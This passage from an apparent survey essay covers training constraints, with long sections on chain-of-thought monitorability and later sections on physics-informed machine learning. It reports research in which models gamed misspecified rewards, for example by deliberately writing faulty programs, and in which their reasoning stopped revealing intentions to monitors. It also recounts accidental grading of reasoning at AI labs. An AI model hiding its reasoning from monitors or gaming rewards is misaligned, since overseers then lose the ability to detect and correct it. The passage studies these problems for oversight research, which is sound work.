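Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 when the user hints at yes and 0.4 when the user hints at no. If the answers are independent, both are "yes" in 28% of pairs, both are "no" in 18%, and the other 54% are inconsistent. The filter keeps only the consistent pairs, and "yes" makes up 0.28/0.46, or about 61%, of those. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would say "yes" about 61% of the time whatever the user hinted. It would no longer be sycophantic, but its two answers would still differ by chance in almost half of all pairs. A second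 round of filtering would raise "yes" to 71%, and a third to 85%.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether "yes" is correct. Filtering strengthens whichever answer the model already favors, much as the coherence search of Wen and colleagues depends on what the pretrained model already knows. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to have that flaw. They also expect that a model could satisfy φ with answers too cautious to contradict anything. Their remedy is to combine consistency training with ordinary training on correct or helpful answers, and to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point.

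The paper proposes applying the same approach to chains of thought. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low, one can raise the income in the prompt and ask again. The reasoning passes the test if the decision changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have mostly used such tests to measure whether explanations are faithful, but the result could also serve as a reward. This is appealing because people need only specify how answers should relate, which is often easier than supplying the right answer. The paper argues for a research program and does not test it, so it is unknown how much training for consistency would reduce capability.

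### Training for informative reasoning

Another requirement leaves the content of the reasoning open and asks only that it reveal what the model is going to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when this helps a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads the chain of thought to predict some property of the output. Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The mutual information I(O; Z|X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already has the prompt. It splits into two parts:

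I(O; Z|X) = I(Y; Z|X) + I(O; Z|Y, X).

The part I(Y; Z|X) is information about the property, and the rest is information about everything else in the output. From reasoning that only discusses variable names, a reader can learn a good deal about the program but may learn nothing about cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z|X)) over reading the prompt alone. With 0.02 nats of information about the property, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Information about the output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

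The advantage of maximizing I(O; Z|X) anyway is that nobody has to predict which misbehavior a monitor will need to catch. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by several of the same researchers, turns this into a separate stage of training. For each prompt x, the model writes a group of chains of thought z and outputs o. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = [log p(o_i|x, z_i) − log(average over k of p(o_i|x, z_k))] / length of o_i.

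Suppose that, in a group of four attempts, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), about 0.98. If the reasoning were filler that suited every answer equally well, all four probabilities would be the same and the reward would be zero. The method also gives every attempt in the top quarter of the group the same reward, so that training focuses on the least informative chains.

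A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code in which a harmless phrase signals a particular output. To make that costly, the method limits how far the probabilities of outputs after a given chain of thought, p, may move from those of the original model, q. It measures the change by the χ² divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(o)²/q(o) − 1,

and requires it to stay below a limit ε. With two possible outputs, moving from 50/50 to 70/30 gives a divergence of 0.16. Reversing what a phrase means, so that an output which used to follow it 10% of the time now follows it 90% of the time, gives about 7.1, far above the limits of 0.5 and 1 in the experiment below. The designer chooses ε, and training adjusts the weight on the divergence to meet it, just as posterior regularization solves for λ to meet a bound.

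The researchers first made GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, harder to monitor by training it to reason more briefly. Developers often train models this way because long reasoning is expensive to run, but it can remove steps that a monitor needs. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for length. The penalty applied only when every attempt in a group was correct, and it rose from 0 at the median length to 1 at the longest. For example, if four correct attempts use 200, 300, 400 and 600 tokens, the median is 350, so the third attempt loses 0.2 and the fourth loses 1.

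A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two, so a perfectly legible chain with a coverage of 1 would score 2. After 200 steps of compression, the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The researchers then trained the compressed model with the new method at ε = 1. In the table, 100% recovery means a return to the original score, and 100% of savings means reasoning as short as the compressed model's.

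| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: compressed | Accuracy: after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

The model thus regained more than half of the lost monitorability on GPQA while giving up a fifth of the savings. Both stages of training used GPQA questions, so MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and the AIME competition are better tests of whether the effect generalizes. The effect also appeared on these two tests, but it was weaker. Accuracy rose slightly on all three tests, which suggests that making the reasoning more informative did not make the answers worse. Rewarding the average information in a group, without focusing on the least informative chains, gave lower monitorability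 scores on every test.

The changes are small in absolute terms. Compression lowered the score by 0.31 points on a four-point scale, and recovering 56.3% of that is about 0.18 points. The paper's table for the comparison with average information lists the recovered model at 3.465 on GPQA, below the 3.480 given elsewhere for the compressed model, so the two sets of scores probably come from separate gradings. A judge's opinion that a chain of thought is complete and readable is only indirect evidence that a monitor could use it to catch misbehavior.

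The recovery training used neither the judge nor any monitor, so the model was not trained to satisfy a particular reader. The method therefore differs from rewards that grade the content of a chain of thought, which critics expect to teach models to hide their reasoning.

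## The case for keeping training pressure off written reasoning

Critics object that grading a model's reasoning makes it unreliable evidence of how the model reached its answer. Developers train answers to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking answer is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it. When developers reward only the outcome, they don't train the chain of thought to look good. Korbak and colleagues point out that it may therefore contain information that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

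Suppose an assistant prepares 100 reports and, in 10 of them, guesses a figure instead of looking it up. It mentions the guess in its reasoning for 8 of those 10. If the reasoning doesn't mention a guess, a reader can be fairly confident in the report, because only 2 of the 92 such reports contain one. Now suppose the developers penalize any mention of guessing, and the assistant then guesses in 8 of 100 reports but mentions it in only 1. Mentions have fallen by almost 90%, which looks like success, but guesses have fallen by only 20%. Of the 99 reports with no mention, 7 now contain a guess, so the absence of a mention is weaker evidence than before that the assistant didn't guess.

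OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing unwanted thoughts can change what a model writes more than what it does. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It found that light pressure could improve both performance and behavior, but advises extreme caution even then. A company that wants to show users only presentable reasoning can have a second model summarize it and leave the original unchanged.

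Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in ungraded reasoning. First, hard tasks require written reasoning, because a model does only limited computation per token and has to write out the steps of longer work. Models usually write those steps in ordinary language because they learned from human text, though this isn't guaranteed. Second, models tend to write out some reasoning even when they don't need to.

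Some training pressure remains even when no grader scores the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can change the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could also, over many training runs, favor models whose reasoning the monitor does not flag. For similar reasons, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing reasoning to the public. Publishing it could let users report problems, but companies might feel pressure to make the text look safe.

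### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the reward on the output

Avoiding every reward on reasoning would rule out some that are probably harmless. A reward on the reasoning may agree with the reward on the output, be independent of it, or conflict with it, a distinction that Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) draw in the title of their paper, *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite that paper as evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict.

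A reward for clear notation and a reward for correct answers can push training in the same direction. Suppose a model solving algebra problems gets a small bonus for defining each symbol before using it. Clear definitions help prevent mistakes, so attempts that earn the bonus also tend to have correct answers.

A bonus for numbering the lines of a solution is probably independent of the answer, because a model can number its lines and still do the same algebra.

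A constraint on reasoning can conflict with the reward for the output. Suppose a model that writes limericks receives 1 if the poem rhymes and loses 0.4 if its reasoning lists rhyming words. A rhyming poem scores 1 without a list and 0.6 with one, while a poem that doesn't rhyme scores 0 without a list. Training therefore favors finding rhymes without writing down the search. The poems may be just as good, but the reasoning no longer shows how the model wrote them.

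It can be hard to judge in advance whether a reward on the reasoning will agree with the reward on the output, conflict with it, or be independent of it. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language slightly lowered performance, which suggests a mild conflict, though the choice of language might seem independent of the answers. A penalty on length may agree with the output reward on easy questions, where it removes rambling, and conflict with it on hard ones, where it removes steps the model needs.

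A designer also has to know what the output reward actually encourages. A rule that reasoning should stick to the user's request is compatible with an output reward that measures how well the answer meets that request. But if the reward has an unnoticed flaw, such as scoring long answers higher, the same rule may conflict with it. The designer wouldn't know about the conflict and so wouldn't know to remove the rule.

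### What developers do, and what went wrong

Leading developers say they try to avoid training on reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the grader in deliberative alignment, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra it calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its public report on the model's testing, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

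Practice has fallen short of these policies. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three cases. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid doing so. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Another error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed this error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview and reported that it exposed about 8% of episodes.

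Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the largest error. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode. If it affects 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research therefore also suggests an automatic test that alters the reasoning in some attempts, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

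It is harder to establish how much damage these accidents did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Greenblatt suspects that the models do not strongly distinguish their reasoning from their answers, so ordinary training on answers affects both. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring reasoning when it argued that the model was safe, and does not take the accidents as typical of the company's safety work.

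The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that some graders had also seen its models' reasoning. Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI published an investigation in May 2026, which Redwood Research examined in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

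OpenAI's researchers concluded that exposing the reasoning to graders probably had no substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. They also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected. In separate experiments, they deliberately graded reasoning, nearly always on more samples than were affected in any released model, and this did not change the properties they tested.

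Redwood Research mostly agrees, and writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It is still concerned about small effects in very large training runs. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. If the run had 10 trillion tokens, 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

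An average score can also barely change when a rare behavior disappears. If a model mentioned an undesirable goal in one attempt out of 1,000 and then stopped, an average on a scale from 0 to 1 would move by at most 0.001. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3%. If it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model took it, but developers would have lost early evidence about the model's goals.

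### Reasoning that nobody graded

The main difficulty for this view is that leaving reasoning ungraded does not keep it informative. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using rewards that depended only on the output. For each of three tasks, they trained one version of a model with a correct reward and another with a misspecified reward. Both versions received the same prompts, so the prompts did not indicate which reward was in use.

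- In the length task, the model had to answer within a word limit. The misspecified reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model divided a score between two responses that people had rated equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The correct reward favored an even split, and the misspecified one favored giving Gemini 90%.
- In the coding task, the correct reward required a program to pass all ten tests. The misspecified reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

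The rate of unintended behavior averaged 87% under the misspecified rewards and 5% under the correct ones. A separate language model monitored the stated task, the prompt and the reasoning for signs that the model was pursuing some other aim. It flagged only 18% of the cases in which the output showed the unintended behavior.

In the length task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mostly about what the prompt asks, while training changes their outputs to suit the reward. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. A more capable monitor helped somewhat on length and coding but not on judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

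The contradiction between prompt and reward only partly explains the low monitorability. When Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating the limit, monitorability stayed low, improving for only one of the three models. That model's reasoning listed many topics to cover, which showed that a long answer was coming.

Another test shows that reasoning can influence an output without alerting a reader. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained model and let it write the answer. In the length task, reasoning that never stated the unintended aim led to overlong answers almost as often as reasoning that did, apparently because a list of topics was enough to produce them.

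To make the reasoning more informative, they tried to work out what each reward encouraged and tell the model. They saved attempts from throughout the first training run, picked the five questions whose attempts varied most in reward, and asked a language model to write eight possible descriptions of the reward. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. One description included the claim that the reward favored "the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality".

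The researchers then restarted training and included the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The model learned from all the attempts as if the description had not been there, with more weight on those that earned more reward. This resembles deliberative alignment, except that the text describes what earns reward rather than what the designers want. Training changed the model's reasoning even though no grader scored it.

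Yan and Hewitt measured monitorability in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The behavior score is high if the monitor flags unintended outputs and clears the rest. The reward score is the share of attempts the monitor flags from models with the misspecified reward, multiplied by the share it clears from models with the correct reward. A monitor that flags 60% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.54, while one that flags everything scores 0. The table averages the scores over the three models.

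| Task | Behavior score, ordinary training | Behavior score, with description | Reward score, ordinary training | Reward score, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 points out of 100, depending on the measure, and the monitor flagged 85% of the cases it should have caught, up from 18%. The gap between the two scores on coding is partly an artifact, because a program that failed every test did not count as unintended behavior, even if the model wrote in its reasoning that it was making the program faulty on purpose.

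The method also caused false alarms. In the judging task, the description of the correct reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor then flagged models that were behaving as intended. The method did not correct the behavior either, which remained unintended in 79% of cases. If a description reveals that a reward favors faulty programs, a developer would do better to fix the reward. The method may be most useful for finding such flaws.

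These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because their misspecified reward functions rewarded the unintended behavior nearly every time, whereas a flaw in a real training task may do so only occasionally. But the largest commercial models show a similar loss of monitorability from other causes. In March 2026, OpenAI was still reassured by *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report on monitorability.

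OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the trend to ordinary improvements, none of which requires anyone to grade the reasoning. Models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, finds the same link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish its figures.

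Organizations other than OpenAI have reported similar evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models before release for the UK's AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put into words its reasoning about being graded. It also described the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

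### How each side replies

Supporters of ungraded reasoning answer that tests often use tasks that are too easy. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that researchers overstate the problem by studying tasks that don't require a chain of thought, and cites research in which reasoning became more faithful as tasks got harder. The argument is fair for two of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, because a model needs little reasoning to exceed a word limit or favor Gemini. Coding also fits, since the monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the program. But the argument applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

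Supporters of keeping training pressure off written reasoning can also answer that other threats to monitorability are no reason to add grading. If monitorability falls during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of the model, or reconsider an architecture that lets it reason without text. However, Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks training on answers, or on text from earlier models, could plausibly do more damage than the small share of reasoning that graders saw by mistake.

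Supporters of training the reasoning reply that rewards on the output already shape it, so leaving it alone is not neutral. They would rather shape it on purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that rewarding informative reasoning improved monitorability, even in a model that earlier training against a monitor had made harder to read. That reward still puts pressure on the text, and its effect over a full-scale training run is unknown. OpenAI responded to Astra's results by saying that developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its chain of thought.

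## What constraints cost when knowledge is wrong or objectives compete

The dispute over written reasoning is partly about the trade-offs that constraints impose. In principle, a true constraint need not reduce accuracy. If the right answer satisfies the rule, only wrong answers are excluded. The right answer then has the lowest expected error and zero violation, so it minimizes their weighted sum at any penalty weight.

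That argument assumes that the model can represent the right answer and that training can find it. Training sometimes fails even when the equation is correct, as it did for physics-informed networks on convection. A simple model may be unable to represent the answer at all. For example, the straight line u = 1 + at can only approximate e^(−t), the solution of u′ = −u. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the line closest to the curve has a ≈ −0.707. The line with the smallest residual has a ≈ −0.643 and about twice the squared error. A heavy penalty on the residual therefore makes the line less accurate, even though the equation is exactly true.

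The loss of accuracy also depends on how a constraint is imposed. In the climate networks of Beucler and colleagues, enforcing conservation laws with a heavy penalty reduced accuracy far more than building the same laws into the architecture.

### A guess that is off by 1

Wrong knowledge has a cost of its own, which depends on the amount of data. Suppose someone estimates a quantity from n measurements, each with a noise variance of 4, and an expert's guess g is off by 1. Pulling the average measurement ȳ towards the guess means minimizing

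(θ − ȳ)² + λ(θ − g)²,

which gives θ = (ȳ + λg)/(1 + λ). The average has a variance of 4/n, and the wrong guess shifts the estimate by λ/(1 + λ). The mean squared error is therefore

(4/n + λ²) / (1 + λ)².

| Measurements | Error without the guess | Error with λ = 0.4 | Error with λ = 4/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.102 | 0.038 |
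| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0837 | 0.0040 |

At λ = 0.4, the same slightly wrong guess helps with 10 measurements but hurts a lot with 1,000. More data averages away the noise but not the shift, which alone contributes an error of 0.082. The agreement constraint on noun phrases similarly helped most with 10 labeled sentences and hurt slightly with 1,000.

The last column uses the best weight for each n, which is the variance of the average divided by the squared error of the guess. At that weight, a wrong guess never makes the estimate worse. A fixed weight of 4 on the guess has the same effect if the data loss is a sum over the measurements instead of an average.

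The best weight depends on how wrong the guess is, which the expert doesn't know. If the guess were off by 2, the best weight for 10 measurements would be 0.1, and using λ = 0.4 would give an error of 0.53, which is worse than ignoring the expert.

### When a physics penalty speeds up learning

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, prove a similar result for whole functions. They estimate an unknown function f* from n noisy measurements by minimizing

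average squared error + τ‖f‖² + λ‖D(f)‖².

The term ‖f‖² measures the size of the function and its derivatives, so it discourages jagged answers. D(f) is the residual of the assumed equation, and ‖D(f)‖² adds up its square over the whole region. The modeling error ‖D(f*)‖, the size of the residual for the true function f*, matters most. It is zero if the equation is exactly right.

For linear equations, they show that this estimator is a kernel method, a well-studied kind of regression that predicts from the similarity between inputs. Existing theory then bounds the expected squared error. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller noise term, the bound is

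τ‖f*‖² + λ‖D(f*)‖² + σ²N/n,

where σ² describes the noise and N is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the estimate can still vary. A larger λ makes the estimate less free to vary, so N falls and less noise gets into the answer. It also increases the middle term unless the equation is exactly right. This is the same trade-off as in the guessing example.

One worked case uses the equation f′ = 0, which says that the function is constant. With n measurements, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, if the equation is true, and in proportion to n^(−2/3), the best possible rate without any physics, if it is false. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10 with the right equation and about 4.6 with a wrong one. A nearly right equation still helps, because the slower term is multiplied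 by the modeling error, which is then small. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 measurements, the error fell roughly as n^(−1.02) when the true function was constant and as n^(−0.77) when it was 1 + 0.1|x|.

When the equation is wrong, these guarantees require λ to shrink as the data grow. In the constant-function case, the proof uses λ = n^(−2/3)/‖D(f*)‖. If the modeling error ‖D(f*)‖ is 0.1, λ is 0.1 at n = 1,000 and 0.001 at n = 1,000,000. Since the modeling error is unknown in practice, Doumèche and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of training.

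Neural networks need another safeguard because their training usually computes the residual only at sampled points. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, show that ordinary training of physics-informed networks can systematically overfit, with examples where the networks' derivatives become enormous. Suppose the rule is again f′ = 0. A network could form a staircase that passes through every noisy measurement, stays flat at every sampled point and jumps in between. Its data error and measured residual would both be close to zero, so raising λ would not help. A ridge penalty, which discourages large parameters, solves the problem for linear and nonlinear equations. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), an overview of this research, notes that the proven rate for such regularized networks on linear equations, n^(−1/2), is slower than the best possible rate,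 which the kernel method achieves.

Even a correct equation helps only up to a point. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has n measurements of a function and m measurements of its derivatives. More derivative measurements reduce the error up to a threshold, after which only more measurements of the function improve the rate. For example, if a function's slope were known everywhere, only its overall height would remain unknown. The typical error would then shrink as n^(−1/2), whereas the standard guarantee without the slopes is n^(−1/4). With 100 times as many measurements of the function, the error would fall by a factor of 10 instead of about 3.

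Reaching that rate can take many derivative measurements. For slopes on a bounded region, the proof requires at least about n² of them for n values, or 10,000 for 100 values, ignoring constants. The analysis also assumes that these measurements are right on average. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave open whether misspecified constraints can produce similar gains.

### Training on the wrong equation

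Several experiments measure the harm by deliberately giving a network a wrong equation. They also test a remedy that Zongren Zou, Xuhui Meng and George Karniadakis proposed in 2024. If the assumed equation is Ñ[u] = f, training instead penalizes the residual of Ñ[u] + s = f, where s is a correction term that a second network learns from the data.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, use this idea in a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. In one test, the true equation was

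u′ = f(t) + 1.5u(1 − u),

where the last term describes a reaction. The wrong version replaced the reaction with k·cos(u) and let training choose k. The model had 80 noise-free measurements each of u and f. The table gives relative errors. For the last column, the researchers put the learned reaction and the model's estimate of f back into the equation and solved it again from the starting value.

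| Equation used in training | Reaction term | Fitted u | u from solving the learned equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.84% |
| Wrong | 41.8% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Wrong, with correction | 2.7% | 0.34% | 0.66% |

With the wrong equation, the measurements kept the fitted curve within about 3% of the truth, but the reaction term was off by 42%. Someone who checked only the fit would have greatly underestimated the error in the learned physics. With fewer and noisier measurements, the wrong equation also made the model's estimates of its own uncertainty unreliable.

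These results do not show whether a wrong equation is worse than none. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (Ma, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. Its networks receive a whole function, such as the initial shape of a wave, and predict the solution that follows from it. The next table gives relative errors in the solution. In the first row, the true reaction term is a rate multiplied by the concentration u, and the wrong equation leaves out u. In the other rows, the wrong equation adds a term to Burgers' equation or leaves one out.

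| Mistake in the equation | Right equation | Wrong equation | Data only | Wrong equation with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor u missing from the reaction term | 0.09% | 161% | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Extra cubic term | 0.79% | 14.2% | 2.07% | 0.99% |
| Motion of the fluid left out | 0.79% | 8.0% | 2.07% | 1.01% |
| Viscosity left out | 0.79% | 6.6% | 2.07% | 0.95% |

In all four cases, the right equation did better than data alone, and the wrong one did much worse. The harm depends on the weight given to the wrong equation, because setting that weight to zero would leave the data-only method. These experiments therefore measure the harm from weighting a wrong equation too heavily.

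The correction removed most of that harm, but it has limits. In the three Burgers' tests, the solutions were within about 1%, but the learned correction terms were off by 19% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues point out that when data are sparse or noisy, quite different corrections can fit about equally well. A correction free to take any value could also cancel any residual, so the original equation would no longer constrain the answer.

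### Finding a wrong coefficient

A designer who doesn't suspect a mistake won't add a correction. A low training loss won't reveal the mistake either, because the loss measures how well the network solves the equation it was given. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks on fluid in a box with a sliding lid. In one version of the problem, coefficient errors of 5% to 100% changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%, but the loss stayed within the range that different random starting weights produced.

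They propose a check that needs only the trained network. If the residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, the value of ν that best fits the network's output is

ν̂ = (A·B)/(B·B),

where the dots mean multiplying the values at each point and adding up the results. Suppose the documentation gives the equation as u′ = −u, but someone mistakenly trained the network on u′ = −1.5u. Here A is u′ and B is −u. At t = 0, a perfect network outputs u = 1 with slope −1.5, and at t = 1 it outputs about 0.223 with slope −0.335. The formula gives (1.5 + 0.075)/(1 + 0.050) = 1.5, which exposes the mix-up.

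Real networks satisfy their equations only approximately, so the check also estimates how uncertain ν̂ is. On Burgers' equation, it wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. It detected every network whose coefficient was off by at least 2% and 9 of the 12 that were off by 1%. It was weaker for one of the equations used to search for singularities. When the wrong value had also shaped the network's architecture, it missed errors of up to 2%.

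The check compares the network's coefficient with the documented one. If the documented value is wrong, the two agree and the network passes. Only measurements of the real system can expose this error.

### Setting the weight

Designers often choose λ by validation, training with several weights and keeping the one that gives the lowest error on held-out data. This works best when data are plentiful. In the guessing example with 1,000 measurements, ignoring the guess gives an expected squared error 0.08 lower than λ = 0.4 does. But each held-out measurement has a noise variance of 4, so it takes about 800 of them before the difference is twice its standard error. With only 10 measurements in total, when the guess is most useful, validation has very few measurements for comparing weights.

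Validation also misses anything the held-out error does not measure. On Beucler and colleagues' climate task, choosing a network by prediction error alone would favor the unconstrained one, which broke the conservation laws the most.

Another approach is to learn the weight during training. Treating λ as an ordinary parameter fails, because the computer can always reduce the loss by setting λ to zero. One solution treats the residual as random noise with an unknown variance σ². Each point then contributes

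residual²/(2σ²) + log σ

to the loss. The penalty weight is 1/(2σ²), and log σ stops training from making σ enormous. The best σ² equals the mean squared residual, so a typical residual of 0.5 leads to a weight of 2 and one of 0.05 leads to a weight of 200. An equation that the data contradict thus loses influence. Zhou and colleagues learned variances in their noisy tests, but this did not fully protect the model from the wrong reaction term. Its error in u was 2.4%, compared with 1.2% under the right equation. Constraint-driven learning takes a more direct route when labels are available, setting each weight according to how often the correct labels break the rule.

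Lagrange multipliers let the designer specify an acceptable violation instead of a weight. After each round of training, the computer updates

λ ← λ + η(violation − ε),

where ε is the largest acceptable violation and η is a step size. The weight rises while the violation exceeds ε, falls when it is below ε, and never goes below zero. Posterior regularization solves for its λ on the same principle.

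In the one-parameter example from the beginning, the data alone would give θ = 3 and the rule alone would give θ = 1. Suppose the violation, (θ − 1)², must be at most 0.25. With η = 1 and λ starting at zero, θ is 3 and the violation is 4, which is 3.75 over the limit, so λ rises to 3.75. That makes θ about 1.42, closer to the rule than necessary, so λ falls to 3.68, then 3.61, and gradually approaches 3. At λ = 3, θ is 1.5 and the violation is exactly 0.25.

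The final multiplier also gives the rate at which the data loss would fall if the designer relaxed the requirement. The multiplier here is 3, so raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers the data loss by about 0.03. A very large multiplier may therefore mean that the rule is wrong or that the model cannot satisfy it. But the update enforces a false bound as firmly as a true one, and if no model can meet the bound, the multiplier keeps rising.

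### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Two goals really compete when any further improvement in one makes the other worse. Someone then has to choose a compromise, and a weighted sum may never select the one they want. Suppose training can produce only these three models:

| Model | Error on the data | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

Suppose model A has an error of 0 and a constraint violation of 10, model B has 6 for both, and model C has an error of 10 and no violation. A designer who can accept a violation of up to 6 should choose B, because A exceeds that limit and C has a higher error. But no weight λ makes B minimize the sum of error and λ times violation. The sums are 10λ for A, 6 + 6λ for B and 10 for C, so B beats A only when λ is above 1.5 and beats C only when λ is below about 0.67. The minimum switches directly from A to C at λ = 1.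 This happens because B lies above the straight line from A to C on a graph of error against violation.

Training with a basic Lagrange multiplier can have the same problem, since at any moment it also minimizes a weighted sum. The method may raise λ until training switches to C, then lower it until training switches back to A. One remedy is to penalize only the part of the violation above the limit. The totals are then 4λ for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so B has the lowest total for every λ above 1.5. This is one reason to state a requirement as a limit, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend, though the training method must still be able to reach the compromise.

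### Reasoning in Japanese

For language models, it is often unclear whether a loss of accuracy comes from a real conflict between objectives or from the training. DeepSeek reported only a slight loss from its language-consistency reward, and R1 was already good at reasoning in the languages it had to use. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried a more demanding version, training 8-billion-parameter models to reason in Japanese even when the question was in English, which let readers of Japanese check the reasoning.

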